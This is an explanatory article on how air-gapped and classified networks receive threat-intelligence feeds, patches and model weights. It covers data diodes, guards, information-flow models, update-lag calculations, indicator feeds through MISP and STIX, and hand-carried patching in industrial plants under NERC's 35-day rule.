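# Moving threat intelligence and security patches into air-gapped and classified networks

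## How isolated networks receive updates

An isolated network is a computer network with no ordinary internet connection. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use such networks for classified work, and operators of power stations and factories use them for operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical processes. Some isolated networks have no outside link, while others connect to outside systems only at a few controlled transfer points. Their machines run much the same operating systems and security products as machines elsewhere, but the makers of those products assume that customers can download updates every day.

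The strictest arrangement is an air gap, in which a protected network has no network connection to outside ones. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2020), defines air-gapped systems as having no physical connection and no automated logical connection between them. Under that definition, systems remain air-gapped even if a person carries a disc between them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), a guide to moving data between networks of different sensitivity, is stricter and warns that passing removable media between two systems in effect bridges the gap.

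Operators accept the inconvenience because software defences can fail. A firewall is a program, and an attacker who finds a flaw in it can change its rules. Well-funded attackers look for zero-days, which are flaws that have no patch yet. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes physical separation as one way in which high-value targets defend themselves. It adds that AI is speeding up the discovery of zero-days, which may expose more organisations to them. Industrial plants have a further reason to isolate their networks, which frequently contain obsolete products because equipment stays in service for so long, according to *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. When a machine's manufacturer no longer issues patches, operators have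 to rely on isolation to protect it.

A security domain is a set of systems under one security policy, such as all systems cleared for secret data. When data moves between two domains, the more sensitive one is called the high side and the less sensitive one the low side. The labels are relative, so a secret network is the high side when it receives files from the internet and the low side when it sends them to a top-secret network. In a factory, the control network usually counts as the high side even if nothing on it is secret, because a wrong command there can damage equipment or injure people.

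### What has to cross

Many of the updates an isolated network needs are reference data for its security tools. A signature is a pattern that a tool uses to recognise known malicious code or traffic. An indicator is a single item that a machine can match, such as a domain name or the hash (a short digital fingerprint) of a harmful file. Indicators are part of threat intelligence, which also includes broader information about attackers, their addresses and their techniques. A vulnerability feed is a regularly updated list of known software flaws, with their severity and whether attackers are exploiting them. Without a current feed, the administrators of an isolated network do not know which of their programs have newly discovered flaws.

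The other updates change the machines themselves. Patches repair flaws in programs that the network already runs. Software packages add new programs or new versions of old ones, often along with other packages they depend on. The newest kind of update is model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running OpenAI's o3 reasoning model. Computers on a classified network cannot reach a model maker's servers on the internet, so the weights have to be brought inside. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes.

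Lists of threat indicators are easier to inspect than patches. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that the more complex the data, the harder it is to gain confidence in the process that verifies it, and the greater the risk of importing malware. A list of indicators has a fixed format, so a short program can confirm that every line holds a well-formed hash or domain name and nothing else. A well-formed indicator may still be wrong, which can lead a security tool to block a legitimate file. A patch is harder to verify because it consists of instructions that a computer will execute, and checking its format cannot establish what those instructions will do in every circumstance.

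### Three routes in

The oldest route is hand-carried media. Someone downloads the updates on a connected machine, copies them to a disc or USB drive, scans the media, takes it to the isolated network and loads the contents there. Microsoft documents a typical case for its update servers, in which the administrator exports the catalogue of updates to a compressed file, copies that file and the updates to the top server of the disconnected network, and imports them. The link exists only while the media is in the machine, so an attacker has less opportunity than with a permanent connection. But Story and den Besten call the method cumbersome and insecure, and the Australian guide notes that removable media has no content filtering, detailed audit trail or check on where the data originated unless an organisation adds its own controls.

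A data diode replaces the courier with a permanent link whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction. In one common design, only the sending side of an optical fibre has a working transmitter. Unlike with a firewall, no software flaw can reverse the flow. Commercial diodes can cost more than $100,000, although Story and den Besten built one from ordinary network parts for about $70. A diode controls only the direction of data, so one that points into a secret network will deliver malicious files as readily as useful ones. Operators therefore place separate inspection equipment around it.

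The third route is a guard, which inspects and filters each item, then releases or blocks it. Guards are part of cross-domain solutions, approved systems that control access or data transfer between security domains. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's introduction, *Cross-Domain Solutions 101*, distinguishes solutions that let a user view several networks on one machine from those that move data between networks, and puts both diodes and guards in the second group. In practice, engineers combine them, using diodes to enforce direction and a guard to examine content. Such systems are expensive to run, need specialist staff, and can lead people to trust the equipment too much. The NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) rejects the idea that a single appliance between two networks can eliminate risk. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*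 reports that the guidance treats a transfer as a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in the data as it moves.

### Why imports threaten integrity first

The classic rule for protecting secrets permits imports. It goes back to Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, a mathematical study for the research organisation MITRE. In its usual form the Bell-LaPadula model has two parts: a program may not read data above its own level, and it may not write data to a lower level. Information can then rise but cannot sink. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, gives the simplest version, with just two classes, L for low and H for high. Flows within a class are always permitted. Between the classes,

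L → H is permitted, and H → L is forbidden.

Moving a public patch into a secret network sends information in the permitted direction, from lower to higher classification. The transfer discloses nothing secret, so confidentiality alone gives no reason to delay it.

A patch may do damage after it arrives. Bell-LaPadula does not prevent this, because it restricts only who learns what, and malicious code that moves to a higher classification level breaks neither of its two rules. In 1983 the computer scientist Fred Cohen demonstrated this weakness with a virus that took eight hours to write and penetrated a system that its users had believed secure at several levels. Such code threatens integrity (the assurance that nobody has altered data or systems without authority) and availability, since a damaged system may stop working.

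A second model, named after Ken Biba, protects integrity by reversing the permitted direction of flow. As Story and den Besten summarise it, if a high-integrity system cannot receive information from lower-integrity ones, they cannot compromise it. Biba therefore forbids the flow from L to H that Bell-LaPadula allows. If an organisation strictly applied both rules to a network it treated as high in both confidentiality and integrity, it could neither send data out nor take data in, and the network would never receive a patch. Every import is therefore an exception to the integrity rule, and the checks at the boundary exist to reduce the risk to a tolerable level.

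The direction of a diode also depends on the choice of rule. On a classified network it normally points inward, so that updates can enter and secrets cannot leave. In a power station the main concern is outside interference, so the diode often points outward, letting sensor readings reach the company's offices but allowing nothing back along the same line. A plant with an outward diode still needs someone to bring in patches by hand.

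Updates are unusually useful to attackers because installers often run with administrator rights and the same package goes to many machines. Cryptographic checks can confirm that a file came from its maker and that nobody altered it on the way, but they don't detect the maker's mistakes or tampering before release.

### What a missing return path removes

On connected networks, updating depends on data that flows in both directions, as it does in Configuration Manager, Microsoft's product for managing large numbers of computers. According to Microsoft's *About the service connection point in Configuration Manager*, the product in online mode checks for updates every 24 hours and downloads new ones available for the customer's infrastructure and product version. It also sends diagnostic and usage data to Microsoft once a week, according to *how diagnostics and usage data is collected*. Microsoft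 requires at least a basic level of this reporting and uses it, among other things, to keep the product up to date.

A disconnected site has to reproduce the exchange by hand. Microsoft's *Use the service connection tool for Configuration Manager* describes the steps. The administrator runs a tool inside the network that writes the usage data to a file, then takes the file to a computer with internet access. There the tool uploads the data and downloads updates, which the administrator carries back and imports. Many isolated networks forbid taking data out, which this procedure requires. In *NEW Service Connection Point*, a support forum post, an administrator using the name Fandangos reported having several air-gapped installations and no permission to take out the usage files the tool expected. One forum post is thin evidence of how common this problem is, but the problem follows directly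 from the design.

The prohibition covers even a software inventory because combining information from two classes gives the result the label of the higher one, which Sandhu writes as L ⊕ H = H. A public list of software flaws is low, but matching it against the high list of programs on a secret network produces a high list of the flaws that network has yet to repair. That list would be especially useful to an attacker. Sandhu allows some information to go down after it is sanitised, as an exception outside the normal scheme. An organisation can use a guard or a human reviewer for this, though this adds delay. Without such an exception, the team on the low side must work from an old inventory or send updates for every product that the high side might be running.

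A receiver behind a diode cannot request lost data or missing files. When Story and den Besten sent data through their diode with netcat, a basic transfer program with no added protection against loss, only 93.89% of transfers succeeded. Software that sends redundant data reduces such losses, but it cannot supply a file the sender forgot to include. If a package depends on another that nobody included, staff on the high side will discover this during installation, and someone will have to tell the staff on the low side.

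The low-side team also loses confirmation that updates were installed. It can record what it sent and when, but it cannot see whether an update installed correctly, failed halfway or is still waiting in a folder. A central office that counts deliveries may therefore believe a network is current when it is months behind. Someone on the high side has to check which updates the machines have installed and keep the record there.

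These losses bring some protection. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's list of main threats includes an attacker who sends malware up to the high side to leak data back down through the return path. Without a return path, malware may still corrupt files or stop machines, but getting data out is much harder.

### Adding up the delay

Update lag is the time from an update's public release to its working installation on the isolated network. It is the sum of five parts:

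update lag = wait for the next transfer + checking + transfer + testing + installation

Checking covers malware scans and approvals at the boundary. Transfer across the boundary may take minutes through a diode and a day or more by courier. Testing means trying the update on the high side, usually on a few spare machines, to see whether it breaks anything. Installation ends when the update works on all the machines that need it, and on a large network the last machine can be finished long after the first. Some sites change the order, for instance by checking files before the courier is due to leave, but each step still adds to the total time.

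If transfers take place every T days, an update released u days after the last transfer waits T − u days for the next one. If releases are equally likely at any point in the interval, the average wait is T/2 and the longest is T. A connected server that checks for updates every 24 hours has an average wait of half a day. A monthly courier run (T = 30) adds an average of 15 days, and up to 30, before any checking starts.

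An example with invented but plausible figures for the other parts shows how much a faster route can help. In this example, checking takes 2 days, the courier's journey 1 day, testing 7 days and installation 5 days. The diode runs continuously, and updates cross it in negligible time.

| Route | Average wait | All other parts | Average lag | Worst lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly courier | 15 days | 15 days | 30 days | 45 days |
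| Weekly courier | 3.5 days | 15 days | 18.5 days | 22 days |
| Continuous diode | about 0 | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |

Switching from monthly to weekly deliveries saves 11.5 days on average. Replacing the weekly courier with a diode saves only 4.5 more, because people still have to check, test and install the updates. In this example, an organisation that already has weekly deliveries would gain more by halving its testing and installation time, which would save 6 days, than by buying a diode.

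The average wait of T/2 assumes that transfers are evenly spaced and that release dates are unrelated to the courier's schedule, which is not always true. Microsoft issues its main security patches on the second Tuesday of each month. A monthly courier who leaves the next day carries them one day old, while one who leaves the day before can't bring them until the next trip, about four weeks later. Uneven spacing also lengthens the average wait. If the gaps between deliveries alternate between 10 and 50 days, the mean gap is still 30 days, but five in six updates will appear during a long gap, and the average wait rises from 15 days to nearly 22.

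An incomplete delivery delays the update by another full interval. If the monthly courier brings a patch without a required file, and staff on the high side discover this on import, the missing file arrives 30 days later, and the average lag in the example rises from 30 days to 60.

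## A threat-intelligence feed sent through a data diode

Lists of indicators suit a data diode because they are small and easy to check. They also go stale faster than most other updates, so a site that receives them late may gain little.

Many organisations exchange indicators through MISP, an open-source sharing server. MISP groups indicators into events, each describing one incident or campaign, and exports them in several formats. One is STIX (Structured Threat Information eXpression), which the US Department of Homeland Security and MITRE developed so that different organisations' tools could read the same threat data. A STIX file can describe attackers and their techniques as well as single indicators, as Jin, Kim and colleagues explain in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (2024).

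An isolated network can run its own copy of MISP. *Bridging the Gap* (Dauster, 2024) describes a project that packages the server as container images, which are files that hold a program and everything it needs to run. An administrator downloads the images on a connected machine, checks their cryptographic signatures as the MISP project instructs, and carries them across. On the isolated side, a script moves the existing data into the new version and keeps the old version in case the update fails. The threat indicators must be delivered separately and much more often.

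### The route of one batch

Suppose an outside analyst adds an event about new malware to an open MISP server. The event contains the hash of an infected document, the domain name and IP address of the attacker's server, and a description of how the document launches other programs when someone opens it.

A program on the low side exports this event with everything else that has arrived since the last batch. It has to respect the sharing limits that the event's author set. MISP's synchronisation guide (2025) lists five distribution levels: the author's organisation only, organisations on the same server, directly connected servers, all servers connected to those in turn, and a named group. Training slides from CIRCL (2026), the Luxembourg incident-response centre that helps develop MISP, also recommend filtering exports to keep noise and restricted data out of detection tools.

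The program then writes a manifest that gives the batch number and lists every file with its hash, and signs the manifest with a private key. The hashes are enough to detect damage in transit. The signature is needed to prove who made the files, because an attacker who alters a file can compute a matching hash but cannot produce a valid signature without the key.

The batch then goes to a sending proxy, a computer between the open server and the diode. *Sharing Threat Intelligence Between Networks* (Önder, 2025), a page from a company that sells diodes, describes two ways to load the data onto the proxy. Someone can upload an exported file, or the proxy can fetch new events from MISP at set intervals through the server's web interface. The proxy divides the data into packets and sends them as light along an optical fibre. A receiving proxy on the far side reassembles them and makes the file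 available to systems there.

A program on the high side verifies the signature and hashes and confirms that the batch number follows the previous one. At many sites a guard also filters the content. The isolated MISP server then imports the events and passes the indicators to detection tools, which compare them with stored files and local logs. The isolated network has no route to the attacker's server, so blocking the server's address adds little protection. But if a log shows that a machine tried to reach that address, the machine is probably infected, perhaps from a USB drive.

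OpenCTI, another open-source platform, uses much the same route. Filigran's *OpenCTI (6.0.10+) in Air gap/diode environments* explains how the connected copy writes STIX data to files, a separate tool moves them, and an import program loads them on the other side. Each file also records the data's source so that the isolated copy can show it. In Filigran's example, the outgoing folder keeps files for seven days. If the transfer tool failed for longer than that, some batches would be deleted before they crossed, and staff on the isolated side might assume there had been no new intelligence. If the batches are numbered, staff can see the gap once transfers resume. If the connected side also sends batches on a fixed schedule, even when they are empty, staff will notice an outage while it is happening.

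### Why ordinary protocols fail

Most internet services use TCP, which depends on replies. The sending computer requests a connection, waits for an answer before sending data, and resends anything the receiver does not acknowledge. No answer can return through a diode, so the sender never transmits any data. MISP servers synchronise through web requests, and TAXII, the standard protocol for exchanging STIX data, runs over encrypted web connections. Both normally depend on TCP, so each side of the diode needs a proxy.

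Simpler exchanges fail too. Before a computer sends data across a local network, it normally broadcasts a request for the receiver's hardware address. The reply can't cross back through the diode, so an administrator has to enter the address by hand, or the program has to broadcast the data.

Diode software therefore uses UDP, a protocol that sends packets without opening a connection or waiting for acknowledgements. UDP does not repair losses, so the sender has to supply spare data in advance. The simplest method is to send every packet twice, which adds 100% more data. An error-correcting code adds less. The sender computes repair packets from each group of data packets, and the receiver uses them to rebuild missing ones. One setting of the program UDPcast adds 32 repair packets to every 128 data packets, or 25% more data, and the receiver can lose any 32 of those 160 packets and still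 recover the whole group.

Dave's master's thesis, *Air-Gapped Network*, proposes restoring acknowledgements for whole files so that the sender can detect whether a transfer finished. This confirmation requires a return path, which a network that forbids outbound data does not have.

### A diode made from ordinary parts

The $70 diode that Story and den Besten built has two media converters, which turn electrical network signals into light and back, and a fibre splitter. The splitter sends the light both to the receiver and back to the sender's input, because the sending converter will not start without an incoming signal. No fibre runs from the receiver's transmitter port, which the builders covered with electrical tape.

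They connected two small Linux computers through the diode and sent one gigabit (125 megabytes) of random data again and again, usually 10,000 times for each configuration. These were the fastest settings at which every transfer succeeded:

| Program | Protection against loss | Time for 1 gigabit | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| lidi | Error-correcting code, 50% extra data | 1.61 s | 621 Mbit/s |
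| pydiode | Every packet sent twice | 2.35 s | 426 Mbit/s |
| UDPcast | Error-correcting code, 25% extra data | 3.98 s | 251 Mbit/s |

All three are far faster than an indicator feed requires. A list of 500,000 internet addresses, at 16 bytes each, takes up 8 megabytes and would cross in about 0.15 seconds at pydiode's rate.

In the Linux tests that tracked individual packets, 99.99% of the missing packets had crossed the fibre and reached the receiving computer, which discarded them because the receiving program read too slowly and its buffer overflowed. Sending more slowly did not always help. With a simple receiving program that read from the network and wrote out the data in a single thread, 99.6% of transfers succeeded at full speed but only 33% at 500 Mbit/s. Writing the data in a separate thread solved most of the problem.

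Code size matters as well as speed when choosing a program, because a security team may want to examine the code that handles incoming data. Pydiode, which Story and den Besten wrote, has 1,887 lines. Lidi has 3,592 lines of its own and relies on libraries with another 887,355. The cheap equipment also had faults. Mac minis crashed after sending data continuously for 35, 48 and 71 hours. Buyers cannot easily judge whether an expensive diode would do better, because commercial vendors publish no reliability figures.

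### The chance that a whole file arrives

Suppose the link loses each block of a file with probability p, independently of the others, and the file has N blocks. The chance that all of them arrive is

P = (1 − p)^N

If the link loses 1 block in 10,000, a file of 100,000 blocks will lose ten on average. The chance that the whole file arrives intact is about e^−10, or 0.005%.

If the sender transmits every block twice, a block is missing only when both copies fail, which has a probability of p², or 1 in 100 million. The chance of a complete file becomes

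P = (1 − p²)^N ≈ e^−0.001 ≈ 99.9%

The receiver gets this benefit only if it combines the two transmissions. If it needed one complete transmission without errors, a second transmission would raise the chance of success only from 0.005% to about 0.009%. A third copy of every block would cut the chance of failure to about 1 in 10 million.

Real losses cluster rather than being independent, because an overflowing buffer discards many packets in a row. If the file still loses ten blocks on average, but in runs of 50, it has an average of 0.2 runs, and a single transmission succeeds about 82% of the time (e^−0.2). Clustering makes one transmission much more likely to succeed than in the first calculation. It also makes the second copy less useful if the two are sent close together, since one run can damage both.

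Pydiode reduces this risk by sending packets in groups of 100 and repeating each whole group, which protects against the loss of up to 100 consecutive packets. Story and den Besten chose that number after seeing clusters of up to 80 lost packets, although one of their Linux trials lost 109 packets close together. The receiver can detect any failure from a hash at the end of the transmission, but it cannot request another copy. An operator can guard against failed transmissions by including the past week's indicators in every daily batch, so that each indicator is sent on seven different days.

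### What one-way flow costs the intelligence

An analyst who finds a suspicious file on an isolated network can't query outside servers about it, as they could on a connected network, and can search only the threat intelligence that has already come through the diode. One advantage is that nobody outside learns what the analyst is looking for.

MISP also lets organisations report sightings, which record that they have seen a shared indicator on their own systems. Sightings help others judge whether an indicator is accurate and still in use. The isolated server can record sightings but cannot share them, so the sharing community receives none from some of the networks that skilled attackers most want to enter.

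Paid services lose some of their value for the same reason. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, interviewed 14 security professionals who used commercial threat intelligence. Eight said they received requests for information as part of their service, meaning they could put questions to the vendor's analysts. Staff of an isolated network could send questions from a connected office, but a detailed question might reveal what they had found on a secret system.

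Errors in a feed can do direct harm if corrections arrive late. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) tracked 47 feeds of internet addresses for nearly eight months and found addresses of popular websites in 21 of them. One feed listed an address belonging to the software-hosting site GitHub. Twelve feeds contained at least one reserved address. Reserved addresses include the private ones organisations use on internal networks. An isolated network consists largely of private addresses, so a tool that blocked everything on such a list might cut off one of the network's own machines. The low side can remove reserved addresses before sending, but other errors are discovered only later.

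When a provider withdraws a faulty indicator, connected customers can receive the correction at their next update, perhaps within the hour. The isolated side has to wait for another batch, and how that batch conveys the withdrawal depends on the type of feed. Li and colleagues distinguish snapshot feeds, which list everything currently valid, from event feeds, which list only new discoveries. After importing a snapshot, the isolated server can delete any entry no longer listed. With an event feed, the faulty entry will stay in place indefinitely unless the provider sends a withdrawal notice or gives each entry an expiry date.

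### How complete and fresh the feeds are

Even a perfect transfer cannot make up for gaps in the feed. Li and colleagues found that most indicators appeared in only one feed. For addresses linked to malware, botnets, spam and software exploits, the share was over 97% in each category. They also compared the feeds' lists of scanners, machines that probe the internet for weak points, with traffic to a monitored block of more than 16 million unused addresses. Together, the feeds listed under 2% of the scanners seen there. Most of the scanner feeds had a median delay of one to three days.

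Expensive feeds had the same problem. Bouwman and colleagues studied two leading vendors in a market where original intelligence cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, but on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of their indicators for those groups overlapped, depending on the type of indicator. In a smaller comparison of 44 cases where both vendors listed an indicator, the later listing came on average more than a month after the earlier one.

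Later studies report mixed results. Jin and colleagues collected about 6 million STIX objects from ten public sources, covering 2014 to 2023. About 72% of the web addresses appeared in these sources no later than on VirusTotal, a widely used service for scanning suspicious files and links. Data on malicious files was considerably slower to appear. *TIBlender* (2026), which tests a system for collecting indicators from social media, found only nine matches with the public feed MalwareBazaar and three with URLhaus, another public feed. It also warns that an indicator is not necessarily correct just because the feeds lack it.

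Indicators for a single threat can keep arriving for weeks. In *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues (2024) tracked six critical software flaws from 2023 in data from 16 providers. The first indicators appeared 2 to 12 days after disclosure for five of the flaws, and 30 days after for the sixth, in the file-transfer program MOVEit. The first MOVEit set contained 44% of the 149 addresses eventually listed, and five days later the providers had listed 98%. A site that imported the first set and then waited a month for the next would have spent that month with less than half the list.

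A low-side team therefore has good reason to merge many feeds, and the diode has ample capacity for them. Analysts' time is more likely to be the limit. The customers Bouwman and colleagues interviewed worried less about missed threats than about false alarms, and an analyst who cannot query outside sources will need longer to dismiss each one.

### Which intelligence survives a delay

Some indicators expire before even a fast route can deliver them. *INFERMAL* (2025), a study of maliciously registered domains, found that phishing sites the researchers did not report to registrars stayed online for 61 minutes on average and nearly 18 hours at most. Splunk's *Manual Feed Download* recommends that customers with air-gapped installations download and import its feed daily. An indicator would then wait 12 hours on average, so most phishing sites would be gone before their names arrived. The loss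 to an isolated network is small because its users cannot open those sites anyway.

*A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) counted 1.52 million malicious domains that VirusTotal first detected between January and May 2026, or about 10,000 a day. An indicator takes an average of 18 days to arrive by the monthly courier in the earlier example, so the isolated copy would lack about 180,000 recent domains on an average day.

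The Pyramid of Pain, devised by the security researcher David Bianco, ranks indicators by how hard they are for attackers to replace. *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026) gives rough times for replacing them. An attacker can change a file's hash in under an hour by recompiling the program, and can rent a server with a new address in a day or two. Redesigning the techniques behind an operation can take months. In the example event, the description of how the document launches other programs would therefore stay useful long after the attacker replaced the document and the server.

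A malicious file never becomes harmless, so its hash stays correct even after the attacker stops using it. Old hashes still have some value on an isolated network because old malware can arrive on an old USB drive. An internet address, however, may pass to an innocent user. Li and colleagues treated addresses from event feeds as valid for 30 days, so such an entry would have 12 days left after the courier's 18-day delay. Some addresses last much longer. In three malware feeds, over 40% of the entries had already been there about two years earlier, though at least one of those feeds rarely removed anything. Even an expired address can help if the site keeps old logs, since searching them may reveal an infection that began when the address was active.

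*A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues, 2026) can be used to estimate how often a delay would leave defenders no time to act. It examined 54 attacks on critical infrastructure between 2010 and 2024 and found 117 public signals, such as a report on the attackers or a sample of their malware, that appeared on or before the day of the attack. The median signal came 23 days ahead. About 27% came within 7 days of the attack and 56% within 30. With a week's delay, roughly a quarter of the signals would have reached defenders too late to give any warning, and with a 30-day delay, more than half would have. These figures probably overstate the value of threat intelligence, because the sample excludes attacks with no public signal beforehand, and defenders might not have recognised the warnings they received.

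Median lead time varied widely by source. It was 32 days for alerts from US-CERT, the US government's cyber-warning service, 11 days for MalwareBazaar and zero for VirusTotal, though the last two figures rest on only a handful of signals. One security company's report on the emergence of the DarkSide group appeared 270 days before the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, and another, on the group's recruitment and techniques, appeared 16 days before it. With an 18-day delay, the second report would have arrived two days after the attack.

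A site that can inspect only a few sources might therefore start with security companies' published research and US-CERT alerts, which together covered 50 of the 54 attacks. Much of that material is prose, which is harder than a list of hashes to check at the boundary and to use on the other side. Jin and colleagues found that only 0.09% of STIX indicators included a rule that a detection tool could apply directly. For the rest, someone on the high side may have to read the description of a technique and write the rule by hand.

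## Hand-carried updates and the 35-day patch rule in industrial plants

Plants with a diode that only lets data out, or with no link at all, cannot receive updates over a wire, so staff carry signatures and patches in by hand. Carrying a patch in may take only minutes, but months may pass before staff install it because the target machine is running a process that nobody wants to stop.

### Carrying antivirus updates on a disc

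In DHS's *Recommended Practice* (2018), the US Department of Homeland Security explains how to update antivirus software in an industrial control system. The layout it recommends has a buffer network, or demilitarised zone (DMZ), between the company's office network and the control system. The server that hands out antivirus updates and patches sits in a DMZ, and each layer of the network exchanges traffic only with the layers next to it. The server therefore cannot contact the antivirus maker, or even the company's own antivirus server on the office network. Staff carry the updates to it instead:

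1. Verify the source of the update and download the files to a computer reserved for this job.
2. Scan the files for malware and check the cryptographic hash of each one.
3. Erase and reformat the USB drive, or take a new disc, and confirm that it is clean.
4. Write the files to the media, then lock it so that nobody can add anything.
5. Load the update on a test system and check that it does no harm.
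6. Scan the media again, in case the test system has written something to it.
7. Install the update on one non-critical machine or section of the plant and check again.
8. Install it on the remaining machines and watch for unusual behaviour.

DHS concedes that this takes more labour than automatic updating but considers it practical, though it gives no timings.

Steps 1 and 2 guard against false updates. Attackers have impersonated update servers and broken into real ones, so staff cannot rely on the web address alone. A digital signature protects better than the hash check, because an attacker who controls the antivirus maker's website can replace both the file and the hash published beside it. DHS accepts this risk on the grounds that the attack takes more effort and the maker is more likely to notice it.

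Steps 5 and 7 include testing because antivirus software can itself stop a plant. DHS knows of cases in which control applications malfunctioned after staff installed or updated it. Scanning uses processor time and memory, which old machines have little of. The test system should closely resemble the real one, because an office computer is a poor guide to how a control system will react. Some organisations have no test system and try updates directly on working machines. DHS recommends updating the office network first, then the DMZ and finally the control network. Within each, the least important machines come first, so an operator's backup console gets the update before the main one. Staff should also back up each machine beforehand if they can.

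Many sites scan incoming media on a separate machine, which security staff call a sheep dip. Like any antivirus installation, it needs new malware signatures. If it has no network connection, its updates arrive on the same kind of media it checks, and staff have to rely on hashes or digital signatures to trust them. A scan also misses malware that nobody has catalogued. DHS cites ZombieZero, a 2014 campaign in which a Chinese company installed malware on handheld scanners and in their updates. A hash check would have passed those updates because they were exactly what the manufacturer had released.

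### The automatic chain

DHS describes a second method, the "daisy chain". The update server in the DMZ automatically downloads its files from a server on the office network, which gets them from the antivirus maker. If both servers check once a day at unrelated times, a new signature file reaches the DMZ after one day on average and two at most. With a weekly courier, the average wait is 3.5 days.

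The chain is faster but loses several protections. Often the only integrity check on automatic updates is a cyclic redundancy check, a short checksum that detects accidental damage but not deliberate tampering. Busy staff may skip the plant's change-approval procedure because the updates install automatically. The chain also needs a standing connection from the office network into the DMZ, between two servers that the recommended layout does not allow to communicate.

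A plant can combine automatic delivery with manual checks by having files arrive on a server in the DMZ and stay there until someone has verified and tested them. This removes the delay of hand-carrying files but keeps a standing network connection, so it suits a segmented plant better than an air-gapped one.

### Why a delivered patch waits

Plants install patches to the control system's own software far more slowly than they install antivirus signatures.

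One cause is vendor approval. A control system's vendor often supports it only with software versions the vendor has tested, and an operator who installs anything else may lose that support. Operators may have to skip some patches until the next certified version appears, according to *The Wretched State of OT Firmware Patching*, a blog post by the software-security vendor aDolus.

Patching can also require a shutdown, because many patches need a restart and restarting a controller can mean stopping the process it runs. aDolus describes annual or biannual patching as typical where a stoppage is expensive. Power Magazine notes that patching in substations and power stations often needs a planned outage, coordination with the vendor and regulatory approval.

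A delay in vendor approval can add a year to the wait for a patch if it makes the plant miss its annual shutdown. Suppose a plant shuts down every April. If a patch comes out in February and the vendor approves it in May, the plant installs it the following April, 14 months after release. Even with instant approval, the average wait for an annual shutdown is six months.

There may be no patches for old equipment. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the intelligence agency that includes the Australian Cyber Security Centre, adds that many operators are tied to long engineering contracts written without security in mind. Some old machines also cannot run antivirus software. Another computer can scan them remotely at intervals, but they are unprotected against malware that arrives between scans.

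Patches also fail. *Guide to Patching OT Devices* (2020), published by SCADAfence, a vendor of industrial security products, describes a user who upgraded a Siemens S7-1500 controller and could then no longer load programs into it. When the user tried to restore the old version, the controller stopped working. Engineers insist on tests because a failure that would be a nuisance on an office laptop can halt production or disable a safety function in a plant.

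According to the same guide, an S7-1500 needed 13 updates in its first seven years to stay fully patched, or about one every six and a half months. At that rate, a plant with 200 of these controllers would need about 370 installations a year for that model alone. If the plant shut down once a year for updates, it could skip the intermediate versions and do 200 installations.

### What the 35-day rule requires

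Electricity is the main industry in North America with a patching timetable. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the security standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them in the United States. NERC's *Cyber Security — System Security Management* (CIP-007) covers patching.

CIP-007-6 is in force as of December 2026, and Rosemond treats it as current in *Security Patch Management*, an article for the regional regulator Texas RE. NERC's *Errata and Supplemental Petition* lists its successor, CIP-007-7, among the revised standards NERC submitted, and FERC approved them in March 2026 in *Order No. 919; Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives their effective date as 1 April 2028, but the formula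 in the same article, the first quarter that begins at least 24 months after 26 May 2026, would put it at 1 July 2028.

Under version 6, a company must keep a list of the sources it watches for security patches. At least once every 35 calendar days, it must evaluate whether the patches released since its last evaluation apply to its equipment. For each patch that applies, it has 35 days from completing the evaluation to install the patch, write a dated mitigation plan or revise an existing plan. A mitigation plan sets out what the company will do about the flaw the patch fixes, and by when.

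The longest permitted delay occurs when a patch comes out just after an evaluation. Suppose the company evaluates patches on the morning of 1 June and a vendor releases a new one that afternoon:

| Step | Latest date | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| Next evaluation | 6 July | 35 |
| Installation, or a dated mitigation plan | 10 August | 70 |
| Completion of the mitigation plan | The date in the plan, which the company can extend | No fixed limit |

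So a company has at most 70 days after a patch's release to decide what to do about it. If releases are spread evenly, a patch waits an average of 17.5 days for the next evaluation, so a company that always used the full time would take 52.5 days on average. The installation deadline depends on the plan. A plant that shuts down every April can write a plan in August that schedules the patch for April and lists protections for the meantime, such as closing the network port that an attacker would need. If it misses that date, a senior manager or delegate can approve an extension. The 70 days also start only when a patch comes out, even if attackers have known of the flaw for months. ReliabilityFirst's *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2018), from another regional regulator, therefore advises companies to look for all vulnerabilities that may affect their systems, including those without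 patches.

Air-gapped control systems of high or medium impact have the same 35 days as connected ones. NERC applies some parts of CIP-007 to medium-impact systems only if they have outside network connections, but the patching rules have no such condition. The monthly courier from the earlier example could miss the deadline, because a patch can take up to 45 days from the start of the wait to installation. If the company evaluated a patch on day 35 and had just missed the courier, it would finish installation on day 80. It would need a mitigation plan or an extra courier trip.

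Systems whose failure would have little effect on the grid do not come under CIP-007, so the patching timetable does not apply to them. In the systems CIP-007 does cover, the patching rules apply only to equipment that can take updates and still has a source of them, so a controller whose maker has gone out of business has no patching deadline. Antivirus signatures have no deadline either. NERC requires a process for testing and installing them but lets the company choose the interval, so a plant could update its signatures twice a year and comply.

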